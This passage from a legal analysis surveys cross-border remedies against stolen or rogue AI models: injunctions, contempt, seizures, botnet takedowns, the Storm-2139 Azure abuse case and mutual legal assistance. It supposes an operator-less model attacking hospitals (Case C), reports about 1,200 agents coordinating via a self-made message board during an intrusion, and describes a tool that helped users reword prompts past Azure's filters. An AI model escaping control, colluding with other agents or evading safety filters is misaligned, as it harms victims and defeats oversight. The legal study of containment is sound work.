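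American plaintiffs name unidentified defendants "John Doe" and fill in the real names later. Rule 65 still limits the injunction to the parties, their employees and agents, and people acting together with them, all of whom must have actual notice. In 2020, the court in *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* questioned a draft injunction that would have bound a wider group, although no defendant had objected. An injunction therefore probably wouldn't bind a stranger who independently downloads leaked weights.

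Claimants turn to third parties to find the real names. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973), a patent owner knew that somebody was importing an infringing chemical and that the customs office had the importers' names. The House of Lords held that a person who becomes mixed up in another's wrongdoing, even innocently, must tell the victim who did it. The claimant has to show that it has arguably been wronged, that it really needs the information and that the respondent is likely to have it. English judges can also forbid the respondent to tip off the customer. Since October 2022 the court rules have expressly allowed claimants to seek permission to serve these applications on companies abroad.

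In the United States, a plaintiff can ask the judge for an early subpoena to a cloud or payment company. A foreign claimant can use a federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, to get evidence from someone in the United States for a case abroad, which is useful because many hosts are American. But the company's records may show only a stolen credit card and the IP address of another rented server, and the claimant then has to start again with the next company.

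None of this helps much in Case C if there really is no operator, because "persons unknown" still means persons.

### Contempt

Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. American judges can fine a defendant daily or jail them until they comply, and can appoint someone else to carry out a final order at the defendant's expense. An English court can imprison a person for up to two years. Hytera's lawsuit against Motorola in China showed how well these powers work against a foreign company.

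In June 2022 Hytera asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its new "H-Series" radios did not infringe Motorola's rights. Judge Martha Pacold in Chicago ordered Hytera on 25 March 2024 to stop pursuing that case, and four days later to withdraw it. Hytera did not withdraw it, and on 2 April the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois banned the company from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day (*Order for Contempt Sanctions*, 2024). The court also gave Hytera three days to send the order to its distributors and customers and to post a notice on its website in the language of each region it served.

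Five days later the Shenzhen court allowed Hytera to withdraw, according to Urgent Communications' *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions*. On 16 April the Seventh Circuit suspended the sanctions. IP Update's *Back in the USA* (2024) explains that the appeals court thought Hytera had done all it could to end the Chinese case. The sales ban and further fines could no longer coerce the company and served only as punishment.

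Two weeks from sanctions to suspension is fast for international litigation, but Hytera was a listed company with resellers and customers in many countries, who would all have heard about the ban. Pacold already understood this in 2023, when Hytera was not paying a court-ordered royalty and she proposed a worldwide sales ban instead of a seizure of assets, as Urgent Communications reported in *Judge rules Hytera parent in contempt*. The assets probably belonged to a subsidiary that was not a party to the lawsuit. A sales ban would put less pressure on a thief who runs a model in secret, because the thief has no resellers to lose.

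The Hytera case is less encouraging about final orders. In December 2020 an earlier judge refused a permanent injunction, citing the difficulties a worldwide ban could cause during the pandemic. The judge instead ordered Hytera to pay a royalty on future sales, which the trade secret statute allows in exceptional circumstances. In July 2024, more than seven years after Motorola sued, the Seventh Circuit sent the question of a permanent injunction back for reconsideration.

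A defendant may also change the product. Hytera launched the H-Series as a complete redesign and paid no royalties on it. After a week-long hearing, the court found the radios substantially the same as the old ones. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025) required Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Someone who retrains stolen weights and renames the model would make a similar argument, so an order should expressly cover models derived from the original. Such drafting may soon become more important because the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026, as Perez reports, to decide in a dispute between Apple and Epic Games whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction that doesn't mention the conduct.

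### When the defendant is out of reach

Contempt is close to an empty threat against a person with no money, staff or travel plans in the court's country. Extradition treaties cover crimes but generally not civil contempt. The order may still deter banks and suppliers that do business in that country from dealing with the defendant, who also risks arrest on arriving there. Byrne, who has represented the American social media company Gab against the British regulator, gives an example of how little a state can do without such leverage. Germany fined Gab under German online speech law and sent notices through the treaty channel for criminal cases, but eight years of attempts produced nothing.

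The claimant can then ask a court where the defendant lives to enforce the order. Common-law courts traditionally enforced only final foreign judgments for a fixed sum of money, which excluded injunctions and interim orders. Canada's Supreme Court relaxed this rule in *Pro Swing v. Elta Golf* (2006), saying that judges could enforce foreign non-money orders in suitable cases, but it refused to enforce the American contempt order in that case. Within the European Union, an interim order from a court with authority over the main dispute can take effect in other member states, though an ex parte order can do so only if the claimant serves it on the defendant before enforcement.

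The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make it easier to enforce one country's judgments in another. It came into force between the EU and Ukraine in September 2023, and for the United Kingdom in July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022, but signing alone does not bind it. The Convention covers final non-money orders as well as money judgments. It does not treat interim measures as judgments, so it cannot be used to enforce an urgent injunction. It also excludes administrative matters, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.

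The Convention excludes intellectual property but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether trade secrets are excluded. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) covers "undisclosed information", which suggests that they are. But the EU's trade secrets directive describes secrecy as a complement or an alternative to intellectual property rights, and creates no exclusive right in the information. A developer should probably assume that trade secrets are excluded. A judgment for breach of a confidentiality agreement is more likely to be enforceable under the Convention, because a court can treat it as a contract judgment.

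Winning that argument might not be enough, because the Convention also requires a link between the defendant or the dispute and the court that gave judgment, such as the defendant's residence there. For wrongs outside contract, its special rule covers only death, physical injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property. That rule would not cover a foreign hacker who copied a file and never lived in the developer's country or accepted its courts' jurisdiction. National law may still allow enforcement, since the Convention sets a minimum.

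In Case B, where the host state's courts are willing to help, asking a local judge for a new order would usually be quicker than having the old one recognised. English courts, for example, can grant interim relief in support of a case under way in another country. The developer then needs lawyers and evidence ready in both countries.

### Worldwide orders against someone else

Sometimes the claimant stops pursuing the wrongdoer and seeks an injunction against a company that the court can reach. Equustek, a small technology firm in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to build a rival device. Datalink left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location, in breach of several court orders. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search site, but Datalink moved the products to new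 pages.

In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two on 28 June 2017. The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not prevent the harm. It added that Google could ask the court to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law. The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong, that the "temporary" order was really permanent, and that nobody had shown it would work.

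Google then went to a federal court in California. On 2 November 2017 Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, relying on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what others publish. The ruling became permanent in December. In April 2018 a British Columbia judge refused to lift the worldwide order, because American law didn't forbid Google from removing the results. The order therefore still bound Google in Canada, where it had a business to protect, even though it couldn't be enforced in the United States.

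The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the same issue twice in 2019. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links about individuals only from its European sites. In *Google v. CNIL*, decided on 24 September, the court held that EU law requires removal across the member states but not globally. On 3 October, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, it considered a user's insulting post about an Austrian politician. It held that the EU directive on electronic commerce doesn't stop a national court from ordering Facebook to take such a post down worldwide, as long as the order respects international law.

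Perez contrasts *Equustek* with *Google v. CNIL*. The results differ, but less than they appear to. In *CNIL*, the European court said that EU law does not require worldwide removal, but that national authorities could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

### The case for and against worldwide orders

The main objection to worldwide orders is comity. If a Canadian judge can decide what Americans find on Google, a Russian judge can decide what Canadians find, and companies may end up following the strictest law anywhere. Worldwide orders also raise free speech problems, because American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and a model served to the public produces text that its users are entitled to read. In Case A, a worldwide shutdown ordered by one government would take a lawful service away from people in countries that had not objected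 to it.

The argument for a worldwide order is that a territorial one is nearly useless against a file. If a court orders the thief to stop running the model in France, the thief can run it in Brazil and attack the same French hospital. I find no good answer to this for model weights, and the argument seems stronger here than in *Equustek*, where a Canada-wide order at least made the products harder for Canadians to find.

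The objections to a worldwide order also depend on what it forbids. Almost every state punishes breaking into hospital computers, so an order against doing it with a stolen model would rarely conflict with local law, whereas an order against a chatbot's political answers would conflict with the laws of many countries. The free-speech objection is also weaker when the order is against a thief. In an earlier stage of the *Bunner* case, in 2003, California's highest court accepted that the DVD-decryption program was speech, but held that a judge could still forbid its publication if it really was a trade secret. That reasoning would not support an order against publishing weights that the developer has already released openly.

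Even a worldwide order does not affect copies that other people hold. For Case A, the best available compromise is probably the Canadian approach, in which the order applies everywhere but the company can ask the court to change it if it conflicts with foreign law.

### Orders against going to another court

When courts in two countries take up the same dispute, one court may issue an anti-suit injunction, which orders a party to drop the case in the other country. Pacold's order about the Shenzhen case was one. An anti-enforcement injunction forbids a party that has already won abroad from collecting on the judgment.

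Around the start of 2025, a U.S. court granted Google a very broad injunction, which Buxbaum (2025) analyses in *U.S. Court Issues Worldwide Anti-Enforcement Injunction*. Google had closed the account of Tsargrad, a Russian media company, in 2020 to comply with American sanctions. Tsargrad sued in Russia, although Google's terms required disputes to be brought in California. The Russian court ordered Google to restore the account or pay a compounding penalty, which eventually passed twenty decillion dollars, a two followed by 34 zeros. Tsargrad then tried to enforce the judgment in nine other countries.

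The judge was again Edward Davila. He applied the ordinary four-part test for preliminary injunctions and barred Tsargrad from enforcing the judgment outside Russia. Google had waited until after the Russian judgment to seek an injunction, and such a delay often defeats the request. Davila avoided this problem by finding an implied promise not to enforce a judgment won in breach of the agreement on courts, which Tsargrad broke only when it began collecting. He acknowledged that the order would keep other countries' judges from applying their own rules, but thought the grossly excessive penalty and the vexatious campaign outweighed that concern. He also barred Tsargrad from asking a Russian court to block the California case.

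A developer in Case A could seek a similar injunction against a customer who breaks a similar agreement and wins a foreign order to keep a model running. It would be much less likely to succeed against a foreign regulator, which has signed no such agreement and can usually claim immunity from another country's courts. Even between private companies the result is uncertain because, as Buxbaum points out, nobody knows what courts elsewhere will do if Tsargrad ignores the injunction and keeps trying to collect.

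## Emergency seizure of servers, domains and data

An injunction works only if someone obeys it, so it is of little use against a defendant who uses a false name and does not intend to comply. A seizure order lets officials take the server, disk or domain name themselves, often before the operator knows a court is involved.

### Seizure under American trade secret law

The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (U.S. Congress, 2016), which gives a developer its best claim over stolen weights, also lets a judge order a seizure without warning the target. The Act reserves this for "extraordinary circumstances". The judge must find that specific facts clearly show all of the following:

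1. An ordinary injunction would not be enough, because the target would evade or ignore it.
2. Immediate and irreparable injury will follow without a seizure.
3. Refusing the order would harm the applicant more than granting it would harm the target's legitimate interests, and substantially more than it would harm third parties.
4. The applicant is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the target took it by improper means, or conspired to.
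5. The target has actual possession of both the secret and the property to be seized.
6. The application describes the property reasonably precisely and, as far as is reasonable, gives its location.
7. The target or its associates would destroy, move or hide the property if they were warned.
8. The applicant has not publicised the request.

A developer could probably show all this against a thief who keeps the weights on a workstation at home. The rule on actual possession makes it harder when the model is hosted. In Case B the thief only rents the server, and the host that physically holds it stole nothing. *Law Enforcement Can Seize Stolen Trade Secrets* (Juarez, Quackenboss and colleagues, 2016) explains that Congress meant the rule to protect companies that unknowingly store a stolen secret. So the Act's strongest remedy probably doesn't cover a stolen model on a rented machine, even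 if the machine is in Texas. The developer would have to ask for an injunction ordering the host to lock the account.

If a judge grants a seizure, a federal officer, typically a US marshal, serves the papers and takes the property. The developer's staff may not take part. If the officers ask, the judge can allow an independent expert to go along and help find the right files on a large machine. The court then takes custody of the disk, and nobody may connect it to a network before the hearing unless both sides agree.

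The hearing must take place within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date, and the developer must prove its case again there. The developer must also post security. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the developer, and Juarez and colleagues list lost profits, loss of goodwill and punitive damages among the possible awards. The total could be large if the seizure takes down a server shared with a hundred other customers.

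Judges seldom grant these orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) calls the procedure "replete with restrictions on its use". In an early grant, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a New York judge sent marshals to take client lists from a former employee who had not responded to earlier orders. In a more typical case, *OOO Brunswick Rail Management v. Sultanov* (2017), a federal judge in California refused a seizure, told the defendant to bring his laptop and phone to court, and ordered Google and the hosting company Rackspace to preserve his email accounts. For a hosted model, the useful part of such a ruling would be the order requiring the hosting company to preserve data.

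A seizure order under the Act cannot be enforced on a server abroad, because the Act gives the job to a federal officer, who has no authority on foreign soil. The Seventh Circuit's ruling in the Motorola case extended the Act to foreign conduct but did not empower marshals to act in Shenzhen. If the developer's own investigators took the disk from a foreign data centre, they would be committing a crime there. The developer needs a local court and local officials, which are assumed to be available in Case B.

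Trademark law is another route in the United States. IPWatchdog's *Handle with Care* (2016) notes that the trade secret procedure resembles an older one for seizing goods with counterfeit marks. Microsoft relied on trademark law in 2011 against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent up to 30 billion spam emails a day. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations, civil orders let it seize servers at several hosting facilities with help from the US Marshals Service. The trademark statute requires the applicant to say where the goods are, but it has no rule about actual possession. A developer might therefore use it against a thief who sells access to a stolen model under the developer's brand name.

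### Search orders in England

The English equivalent is an order against a person. It dates from *Anton Piller v Manufacturing Processes* (1975), in which a German maker of electrical equipment suspected its English agents of passing its secrets to competitors. The Court of Appeal required a very strong case on the merits, very serious potential damage, and clear evidence that the defendant had incriminating material and might well destroy it.

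A search order requires the respondent to let the applicant's lawyers in. An independent solicitor serves the order, explains it and supervises the search. Nobody may enter by force, but a respondent who refuses entry is in contempt. The standard order also requires the respondent to hand over passwords, which is useful when the weights are on a rented server elsewhere.

A search order binds a person, so it can have some effect abroad. In *Cook Industries v Galliher* (1978), an English judge ordered a defendant in England to allow an inspection of a flat in Paris. The statute that now governs search orders covers only premises in England and Wales, but a judge can still order someone within the court's reach to open an account or hand over a file held elsewhere. If the operator is an unknown person in another country, there are no known premises at which to serve the order.

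Judges have also become more cautious about searches. In *TBD v Simons* (2020), the Court of Appeal said it is often enough for an independent expert to copy the respondent's devices and keep the copies safe. Copying a model's weights this way would preserve the evidence but leave the respondent with a working model, so the developer would need a separate order for delivery up.

### Criminal warrants and remote access

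Police and prosecutors have stronger tools than developers do. An American judge can issue a search warrant on probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. The judge can do this by telephone on the same day. Agents can take a server from a cloud company that has done nothing wrong, because the owner of the place searched need not be at fault. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration on this basis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government may also confiscate property used to commit trade secret theft. A developer can't demand a search or confiscation, and has to persuade a prosecutor that the case is worth the time.

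A warrant can also authorise agents to break into a computer remotely. Before December 2016, a federal magistrate judge could generally issue warrants only for property in the judge's own district. Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now allows remote searches outside that district if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if agents are investigating damage to computers in five or more districts. Agents may search the computers and "seize or copy" the data they find.

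The rule does not mention computers abroad. A "district" is part of the United States, and the Justice Department told the committee drafting the rule that it would not authorise searches in other countries. But if a computer's location is hidden, agents may not learn which country it is in until they have broken in. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a child-abuse site on the Tor network, which conceals its users' IP addresses. The bureau used a single Virginia warrant to send tracking software to more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Many judges later found that the warrant had exceeded what the old rule allowed, though most still admitted the evidence. An American judge's approval does not settle whether such a search violates the other country's sovereignty.

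In Case C, the FBI could use a warrant based on a concealed location to look for a model behind an anonymising network without knowing who runs it. The rule on damaged computers would help if the model had hijacked other people's machines. It would not apply to copies on servers that someone rented with a stolen credit card, because nobody has damaged those servers.

### What botnet takedowns have achieved

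A botnet is a network of computers that someone has hijacked with malicious software and controls remotely. It is the closest precedent for a model running in many places, because the same program runs on thousands of machines in many countries and nobody knows who operates it.

The first big civil case was against Waledac, a spam network. Microsoft sued 27 "John Does" in Virginia under laws on computer misuse, spam and trademarks, after what its *Cracking Down on Botnets* describes as months of investigation. On 22 February 2010 a judge ordered 277 domains cut off. Microsoft had asked for the order ex parte (without notifying the operators) because they would have used any notice to move the botnet, as ICANN's slides *DNS Abuse* explain. CRN's *Microsoft Takes Down 277 Waledac Botnet Domains* reports that the domains were probably hosted in China, but this didn't matter because the order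 was directed at VeriSign, the American company that runs the .com registry.

The operators never appeared in court, but they knew about the case. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) recounts that they tried to knock the law firm's website offline and threatened a researcher. In October the court transferred the domains to Microsoft permanently. The infected computers could no longer receive commands, but most were still infected. At the end of August Microsoft had counted about 58,000 addresses with the malware. The old network apparently stayed inactive. A new version of Waledac that stole passwords appeared in February 2012, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Waledac Returns…and It's Serving More Than Spam* (2012).

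In the Coreflood case the US government went further and sent commands to the infected machines. The Coreflood program had been stealing banking passwords for most of a decade. In April 2011 prosecutors combined a civil complaint, criminal seizure warrants and a restraining order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. A court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) describes how agents seized five control servers and then ran two substitutes, which sent a command to stop the program whenever an infected computer requested instructions. Estonia seized several more servers that week after a formal treaty request from the US.

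eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* (2011) reports that these requests for instructions fell by more than 90% in about a week. Stopping Coreflood did not remove it, and it started again whenever the computer restarted. The FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands, all to computers belonging to some two dozen identified victims who had agreed in writing, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2011). By June the botnet no longer posed a threat, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The FBI also had some luck, because Coreflood was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that it did not check whether a command came from its real controllers, as many newer botnets did.

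The takedown of Emotet, malware whose operators broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals, took much longer to prepare. German investigators opened their case in August 2018, and the takedown came in January 2021. Police forces from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part, each under its own criminal law. The Dutch police, who found two of the three main servers in their country, used hacking powers from a 2019 law. Investigators replaced the malware on the control servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as if it were an ordinary update. On 25 April the file uninstalled Emotet. By November 2021 the operators had rebuilt Emotet through machines that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

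PlugX is a spying tool that the US Justice Department says Chinese state-backed hackers used. One version spread through USB sticks, and its operators seem to have abandoned the server that controlled it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that server's internet address for $7, and found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. French prosecutors began a clean-up in July 2024 and offered it to other countries through Europol. In August 2024 the FBI obtained the first of nine Rule 41 warrants in Pennsylvania. By 3 January 2025, when the last warrant expired, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers without first asking their owners. The deletion could not reach infected USB sticks that were not plugged in, which could infect the same computers again, and the hackers have other versions of PlugX.

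Kelihos, another spam network, lasted even longer. Microsoft first attacked it in September 2011, and in April 2017 prosecutors in Alaska sought a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska) against it, under statutes that let the government seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. Spanish police arrested the alleged operator that month. An arrest is probably the best guarantee that a botnet will not return, but no arrest is possible in Case C.

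### How far the precedent applies to a model

These operations against botnets show that courts will approve action against software on thousands of machines without knowing who controls it. They worked technically because infected computers receive commands from a source that can be taken over and used to tell them to stop. This method may not work on a copied model, because someone can run the weights on a machine that never contacts the developer, and no command can make the weights file delete itself.

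Agents that work together need some way to communicate. Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised their own message board during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Taking such a board offline might break up a joint attack, but each agent could carry on alone or move to another board. Peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected computers pass commands to each other without a central server, have posed a similar problem. Police and companies disrupted one of them, GameOver Zeus, in 2014, but this required the FBI, Europol and several national police forces to work together.

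The legal position also depends on what the owner of the machine wants. Hardly anyone wants password-stealing malware on their computer, which made it easy for judges to approve the deletion of PlugX. A person who deliberately downloaded a model wants to keep it and may have a right to. That person would also argue that deleting a file is different from seizing or copying it, an objection nobody was present to raise when judges approved the PlugX warrants.

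### Seizing a domain name

Most civil takedowns seize domain names rather than servers. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the server's IP address in the domain name system. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft Grabs No-IP.com Domains* explains that a seizure changes which name server answers that lookup. The new name server, which the claimant controls, can send visitors to a warning page or to a machine that records who connects.

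Seizing a domain name can cut off a business within hours. A website that sells access to a stolen model loses its customers, and any software that finds the model by name stops working. But the weights stay on the server's disk, and the operator can give customers the server's IP address or register a new name for about ten dollars. If the model makes its own outgoing connections, as an agent attacking a hospital would, it may not need a domain name.

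A seizure can still achieve a lot, judging by the case of Storm-1152, a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts. CyberScoop reports that the group was creating about a million accounts a week before Microsoft took its domains in December 2023. It rebuilt, and Microsoft had to get a second order the following July. But in the roughly thirty weeks after the first seizure, the group had created only about a million accounts, compared with 30 million at its old rate. Microsoft's own list shows a smaller effect, a drop of about 60% in fraudulent sign-ups, perhaps because it includes other sellers too.

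Microsoft asks judges to appoint a court monitor who can approve the seizure of new domains as they appear, so that it doesn't have to start again each time. In a case against Chinese state hackers, a monitor served from December 2021 until June 2025. The same arrangement would suit a case in which a thief keeps reopening a model service under new names.

A domain seizure can also disrupt legitimate users. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives customers fixed names for computers whose addresses change. Microsoft had told the court that No-IP ignored abuse. No-IP's chief executive first heard of the complaint when the court order was delivered to his home. According to a No-IP spokeswoman quoted by Krebs on Security (2014), Microsoft took down four million names to get at about 2,000 bad ones. Microsoft returned the domains within days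 and settled. A judge who had heard from No-IP first might well have noticed that the order would affect many legitimate names.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the closest thing to a domain seizure against a stolen model. The group hijacked customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out access to OpenAI's models, but did not steal any weights. Each customer has an API key, a 52-character string that works much like a password. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make images it prohibits.

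Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Users typed a request into a program called de3u. The program sent it to a relay server, which passed it to Azure with a stolen key so it looked like a paying customer's. The image went to a rented Amazon server in Virginia and then back to the user. De3u also showed users when Azure's filters had rejected a request, which helped them find wording that got through. According to the complaint, the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

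Microsoft sued ten John Does in Virginia on 19 December 2024, almost five months after it noticed the misuse. The court granted an ex parte restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the filings became public on 10 January 2025.

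Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how members of the group then speculated online about who the John Does were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some people wrote to the lawyers to blame others. On 27 February Microsoft asked to name four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Vietnam, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

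Microsoft argued that a Virginia court had power over people in Iran and Vietnam partly because they had chosen .org and .net addresses, whose registries are run by companies in Reston, Virginia. If that were enough, almost anyone in the world with a .com, .net or .org address could be sued there, and a defendant who appeared in court to contest jurisdiction might win. The Amazon server in Virginia and the hijacking of American customers' accounts are probably better grounds for jurisdiction.

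The seizure was enough for Microsoft because the models had never left its data centres. Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself, and needed the court only to take away the group's website and to find out who its members were. If the group had held the weights, it would still have had the model after losing the website. A developer in Case B could likewise use a seizure to cut off the thief's customers, and perhaps to provoke the thief's associates into talking, while it looks for the server.

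### A specialist court for takedowns

*Civil Takedowns*, by Sezaneh Seymour, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, criticises the whole system. It argues that these cases succeed because judges and companies improvise. A takedown is meant to stop harm quickly, often with no opposing party in court, but the claimant has to fit it into trademark law or rules for commercial disputes. Judges differ in how much technical evidence they want and how well they understand it. Each case needs its own expert statements, which are slow and expensive to prepare.

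The company that sues bears nearly all of this cost, while everyone benefits, so only a few rich firms sue. Attackers can rebuild fairly quickly and don't have to go through a legal process to do it. Seymour still thinks temporary disruption is worthwhile because it forces criminals to spend money and makes them lose victims, and the figures for Storm-1152 support her view.

Seymour wants Congress to create a specialist court for takedowns, with its own procedures and technically experienced judges. She bases the idea on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves government surveillance in secret. In the meantime, she suggests that courts adopt standard evidence forms and require less proof for easily reversed steps, such as taking a site offline for a few days, than for permanent ones. The same approach would suit AI models, with less proof required to freeze a model than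 to delete it.

The surveillance court is an awkward model for a takedown court because it hears applications from the government, whereas a takedown court would give private companies power over other people's property. The No-IP case shows the risk of a judge hearing only from the company. Permanent transfers of property might also run into constitutional limits on Congress's power to move cases out of the ordinary courts. Standard forms and a judge on call would avoid most of these problems and could save days.

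Either reform would speed up orders against American companies such as VeriSign, but neither would have helped the FBI get the Coreflood servers in Estonia, for which it had to ask the Estonian police.

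## Mutual legal assistance and faster channels between authorities

In the Coreflood case, the United States sent Estonia a request for mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence or take coercive steps in a criminal case. Only public authorities can make such a request, so a developer or a hospital must first persuade a prosecutor to open an investigation. Governments built the system to collect evidence for a trial that might be a year away. The newer channels mostly collect evidence faster, and few of them give anyone the power to stop a computer that is doing harm now.

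### The path of one request

Suppose a French developer finds its stolen weights running on a rented server in Texas, a version of Case B. The developer complains to a prosecutor in Paris, who opens an investigation against persons unknown and drafts a request. The prosecutor has to set out the facts, the offences under French law, the server's address and what the US authorities should do there, and have the request translated. The prosecutor then sends it to the French justice ministry, France's central authority, which is the office that sends and receives requests under the treaty between the two countries. Without a treaty, a request usually goes through the foreign ministry and an embassy, and the other state is free to ignore it.

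In Washington the request goes to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, whose lawyers check it against the treaty and American law. A search of the disk requires probable cause, a standard that French prosecutors don't use at home, so the lawyers may well ask for more facts. Once they are satisfied, a federal prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant, FBI agents serve it on the host, and the host hands over a copy of the disk. The copy goes back to Paris through the same two central authorities.

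The judge's part may take only an afternoon. Most of the delay presumably comes from waiting in each office's queue, and the prosecutor in Paris can't order any of the offices to hurry.

Police therefore avoid the process when they can. The Council of Europe's *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), based on replies from 42 states, found that police forces contact each other directly 10 to 50 times as often as they use MLA. A French officer could phone an American counterpart and perhaps learn who rented the server. But police can generally share only what they already have or can get without compelling anyone, and courts in many countries can't use this information as evidence. Forcing the host to act still requires a formal request.

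### What a request can obtain

Mutual legal assistance treaties typically cover witness statements, documents, searches, seizures, and the freezing and confiscation of criminal property. US treaties usually also cover any other help that the requested state's law doesn't forbid. A prosecutor may therefore ask for a shutdown, but the treaty doesn't clearly require the requested state to order one, and that state's judges may lack the power to do so.

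A seizure stops the model if officers take the server away. But they often copy the disk and leave the server in place, because a copy is enough for a trial and the host needs its equipment. A prosecutor who wants the model stopped has to ask for the server itself and explain why a copy would not be enough.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, comes closer to giving authorities the power to stop a model. It has 82 parties, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Article 19 requires each party to let its own investigators remove data from a computer they search, or make it inaccessible. The treaty's official commentary suggests doing this with dangerous data, such as computer viruses and instructions for making bombs. A model that is breaking into hospital networks would seem to count as dangerous data too.

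Article 31 then lets one party ask another to "seize or similarly secure" stored data. Article 19 uses the same words for a group of powers that includes blocking access to data, so a state can probably request blocking too. The commentary treats removal as temporary, and the suspect gets the data back if the case fails. The power also applies only to the computer that investigators are searching. Still, it is the closest thing to a stop order in any of the cybercrime treaties, and a prosecutor pursuing a stolen model hosted abroad should request it explicitly.

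### How long it takes

The Council of Europe's 2014 assessment found that states normally took six to 24 months to answer a request, and that investigators abandoned many cases. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama put the American average at about ten months. At the speed calculated earlier, sending a trillion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes, so someone could send it nearly 20,000 times in succession in six months.

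These figures are more than a decade old, and the newest large survey doesn't update them. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) covers the problems authorities reported for 2024 but doesn't measure how many months requests took. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, received 63 detailed replies from judicial authorities in all 27 member states. Of the respondents, 73% named the length of the process as one of their three main problems with countries outside the EU, and 38% named late replies in urgent cases. For requests to other EU states, only 38% complained that MLA took too long.

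The respondents volunteered, so the percentages are a rough guide, but the 197 EU police officers in a separate Europol survey also ranked slow MLA as their main problem. About 41% of the judicial authorities had requested data from abroad that no longer existed when they asked for it. This matters for a hosted model because a host that reuses its disks soon after a customer leaves could easily erase the last trace of where a thief sent the weights.

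Mutual legal assistance can be much faster. Estonia seized the Coreflood servers within days, when American prosecutors were already running the operation and the request was easy to understand. An urgent request about a stolen model might be handled as quickly if the two countries' officials know each other and somebody has prepared the papers in advance, but it would be unwise to count on this.

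### Conduct that must be a crime in both countries

A state can refuse a request for many reasons, and the most important for AI is dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states. Under the Budapest Convention, the two states can name the offence differently as long as the underlying conduct is a crime in the requested state. Many countries require dual criminality only for coercive steps such as searches, but those are the steps that could stop a model. An American judge, for example, can issue a search warrant at a foreign state's request only if the conduct would carry more than a year in prison in the United States.

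Breaking into a developer's network meets this test almost anywhere. China and Russia punish hacking, although neither has joined the Budapest Convention. Copying the weights is less certain to meet the test when an employee was allowed to open the file. The United States and China treat stealing trade secrets as a crime, but England has no general offence of that kind. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who borrowed an exam paper, read it and meant to return it was not convicted of theft, because information isn't property that can be stolen. A prosecutor should therefore describe any break-in, fraud or stolen password in the request rather than rely on the word "theft".

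Running a dangerous model may not be a crime in either country. In Case A, where nobody has stolen anything, a government that thinks the model too dangerous has nothing to prosecute unless the model or its users break some other law. Without a crime to prosecute, the government cannot use MLA, however great the danger. If a country did make it a crime to run such a model without a licence, its prosecutors could start a case, but a host state without a similar law could refuse to search the data centre.

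Case C raises a different difficulty, because hacking laws punish people who act intentionally and there may be no such person. This probably doesn't matter at the start, since prosecutors routinely open investigations against unknown persons, and nobody can rule out a hidden operator until someone has examined the servers. The legal basis would weaken if the evidence showed that the model had been acting alone, but by then police might already have seized the first machines.

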